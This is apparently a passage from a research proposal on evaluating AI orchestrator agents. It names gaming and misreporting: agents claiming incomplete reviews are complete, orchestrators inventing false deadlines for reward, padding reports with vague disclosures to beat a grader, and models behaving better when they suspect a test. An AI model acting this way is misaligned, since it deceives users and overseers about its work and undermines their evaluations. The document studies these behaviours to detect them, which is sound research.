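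Research on single agents suggests that such a test would find problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, depending on the model, the agent claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, so testers should check successful runs too.

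A more capable agent isn't necessarily more open about failure. In *CURA* (2026), a weaker agent solved 113 of 361 computer tasks and declared failure 142 times, while a stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure. *CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the agents were different models, so the comparison can't establish that capability was the cause.

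*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates reporting by giving each model the same known failure and the same missing evidence, then checking whether its report claims anything the model didn't observe. Models made far fewer unsupported claims when they had to report their evidence in a set structure. An orchestrator might also report more accurately if it had to fill in a form with a line for every subagent. Testers should try both with and without the form, because it could hide differences in what the orchestrator would report on its own.

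### A test for misleading messages

Testers divide each delegation message into claims and compare each one with everything the orchestrator had seen when it wrote the message. Each claim is supported, contradicted or without any basis. Targets, such as a time to aim for, don't count as claims.

To detect omissions, testers give the orchestrator a fact that the subagent needs, such as the location of an access key, and check whether the orchestrator passes it on. If it doesn't, they rerun the subagent with the fact added. If the subagent does no better, the omission probably didn't matter.

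Some test tasks should reward an orchestrator for lying to its subagents. For example, a scripted subagent could work better under a false deadline in one set of tasks and worse in another. An orchestrator that invents deadlines only where they help has probably learned to lie for the reward, while one that invents them everywhere may just be careless.

False claims may be rare, so a language model would have to screen a lot of messages. Suppose 1% of messages are misleading, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 misleading and 495 honest ones, so only 15% of the flagged messages would be misleading. People would need to review the flagged messages before reporting a rate. If a thorough check of 3,000 independent messages finds no false claims, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

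### A test for abandonment

Testers make one subagent much slower than the rest and let the orchestrator answer at any time. They count the subagents whose results the orchestrator never read, along with any programs, payments or permissions still active after the answer. They should check again several minutes later, because some software shuts down subagents after a delay.

Subagents that the orchestrator ended cleanly don't count as abandoned. A result counts as unread only if its text never entered the orchestrator's context. If the text arrived and the orchestrator ignored it, testers should record that separately, since the orchestrator may have had a good reason.

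The orchestrator also needs tools that allow it to behave well. The tools that Moonshot AI lists for Kimi K2.5 can't stop a subagent, so a test using only those tools would mostly measure the software rather than the orchestrator's behavior. Testers can estimate the software's contribution by replacing the orchestrator with a simple script that starts the same subagents and never stops them, because any shutdowns that still occur must come from the software.

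### The missing experiment

These tests can show how a finished orchestrator behaves, but not whether its reward taught it to behave that way. Answering that requires training copies of one base model on the same tasks with different rewards:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | $R$ |
| Cost-adjusted | $R - \lambda C$ |
| Outcome plus disclosure | $R - \delta U$ |

Here $U$ is the number of restarts and missing results that the user should know about but the final report leaves out, and $\delta$ is the penalty for each omission. A penalty for each omission is better than a bonus for each disclosure, because an orchestrator could collect the bonus by restarting subagents needlessly and reporting the restarts.

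Researchers would give all four tests to the base model, then to each version halfway through training and at the end. The test results wouldn't affect the reward. Each version would train once with frozen subagents and once with subagents that learn. Subagents that learn might start to discount false deadlines, but they might also do less work, which could look like starving. To tell these apart, researchers would repeat the tests on each trained orchestrator with the original subagents.

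Each reward needs more than one training run. Feng, Goodman and colleagues found that 20 models trained on the same outcome reward admitted between 26% and 90% of failures, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 17 percentage points. If orchestrators vary as much, detecting a 20-point difference between two rewards would take about 12 training runs for each, or 72 runs for three rewards and two kinds of subagent. This is realistic only for a small orchestrator, and a larger one might behave differently. A smaller first experiment could compare the outcome-only and cost-adjusted rewards with frozen subagents, in 24 runs.

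The training tasks must include some where each behavior increases the reward and some where it doesn't. The base model must also sometimes show each behavior, so that training can reinforce it. If the model never writes a false deadline, researchers could first teach some copies to do so occasionally, then see whether each reward makes false deadlines more or less common.

| Result | What it would support |
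|---|---|
| A behavior becomes more common in most outcome-only runs | Outcome-only training teaches it |
| It becomes more common only with the cost-adjusted reward | The pressure to save resources teaches it |
| It rises in some outcome-only runs and falls in others | Outcome-only training leaves it to chance |
| It is common in the base model and training barely changes it | It comes from earlier training, the prompt or the software |
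| It becomes less common in most outcome-only runs | Treating subagents well improves results enough for training to favor it |
| Silent restarts become less common only with the disclosure penalty | Developers have to reward disclosure separately |
| False messages become more common only with frozen subagents | Subagents that learn can discourage lying |

The answer could differ between behaviors. An outcome-only reward might reduce starving, because unused subagents can't help the team, but have no consistent effect on silent restarts. The disclosure penalty has no term for starving or false messages, so if adding it changes those too, honesty towards users may be affecting how the orchestrator treats its subagents.

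### When a model recognizes the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may treat its subagents better than usual. In the experiment on protecting another model, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that it might be in a test.

Artificial errors may also be easy to recognize. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting errors into successful runs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word-based classifier, given each step's reasoning in isolation, picked out the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time in two of the collection's systems. An orchestrator might notice similar clues.

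Researchers can make tests harder for the model to recognize by using failures that happen anyway, such as timeouts and crashed programs, in copies of real tasks. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though this comparison misses cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A language model that judges an orchestrator may overlook the same things the orchestrator did, especially if both come from the same developer. Judges also make mistakes of their own. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three language-model judges agreed only moderately with human experts and disagreed with one another about how often agents had continued an analysis when they should have stopped.

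Training a judge on labeled failures can make this worse. In one of the Who&When Pro systems, the agent's written reasoning always stopped just after the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained judges on these runs, and the judges found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, about 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1. But they had largely learned to find where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

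Ordinary code should therefore do as much of the scoring as possible, since it can count running programs, restarts and money spent without judgment. For the rest, researchers should use judges from several developers and have people check a random sample, including messages the judges passed. They should also test the judges on natural failures. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a classifier reading one turn at a time found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. People can also miss subtle omissions, particularly in long traces on technical subjects.

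### Disclosure in appearance only

To avoid the disclosure penalty, an orchestrator could end every report with "some subagents may have needed more than one attempt". A careless grader would accept this, although the user would learn nothing about what happened.

The grader should match each of the orchestrator's statements to a specific event in the log and ignore vague statements. It should also penalize reports of restarts that didn't happen, or the orchestrator could list every possible failure to be safe. Researchers should use a different grader for the tests than for training, so that an orchestrator that has learned the training grader's weaknesses doesn't automatically pass.

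*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly checks claims of success against a fresh grading of the result. According to the paper, this shows that a report was false, but not that the agent knew it was. Likewise, finding an unreported restart doesn't show that the agent knowingly left it out.

A report can also match the log and still mislead, for example by mentioning a serious gap in the middle of a long list of minor retries. Researchers could ask people to read the report and say what is missing from the work and how that affected the result. This tests whether the report misleads readers more directly than checking it against the log, but it is too slow to use throughout training.

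### Mistaking good management for neglect

An orchestrator that moves budget away from a weak subagent may be doing its job. Experts looking at the same run often disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label every step of 289 runs. The experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code.

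Reviewers should judge each decision by what the orchestrator knew when it made it, without knowing how the run ended or which reward the orchestrator trained on. In and colleagues recommend keeping each reviewer's reasons and reporting how many reviewers flagged a step, rather than forcing them to agree. The rate of starving could then be reported as a range, from the share of cases that every reviewer flagged to the share that at least one reviewer flagged.

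Researchers can settle some disputed cases by restoring a saved run and giving the subagent the budget it didn't get. If the subagent still rarely succeeds, the orchestrator was probably right to move on. Even if it often succeeds, the orchestrator may have made a reasonable choice with the evidence it had. The rerun shows whether moving on lowered the chance of success, but people still have to decide how much evidence an orchestrator should gather before giving up on a subagent.
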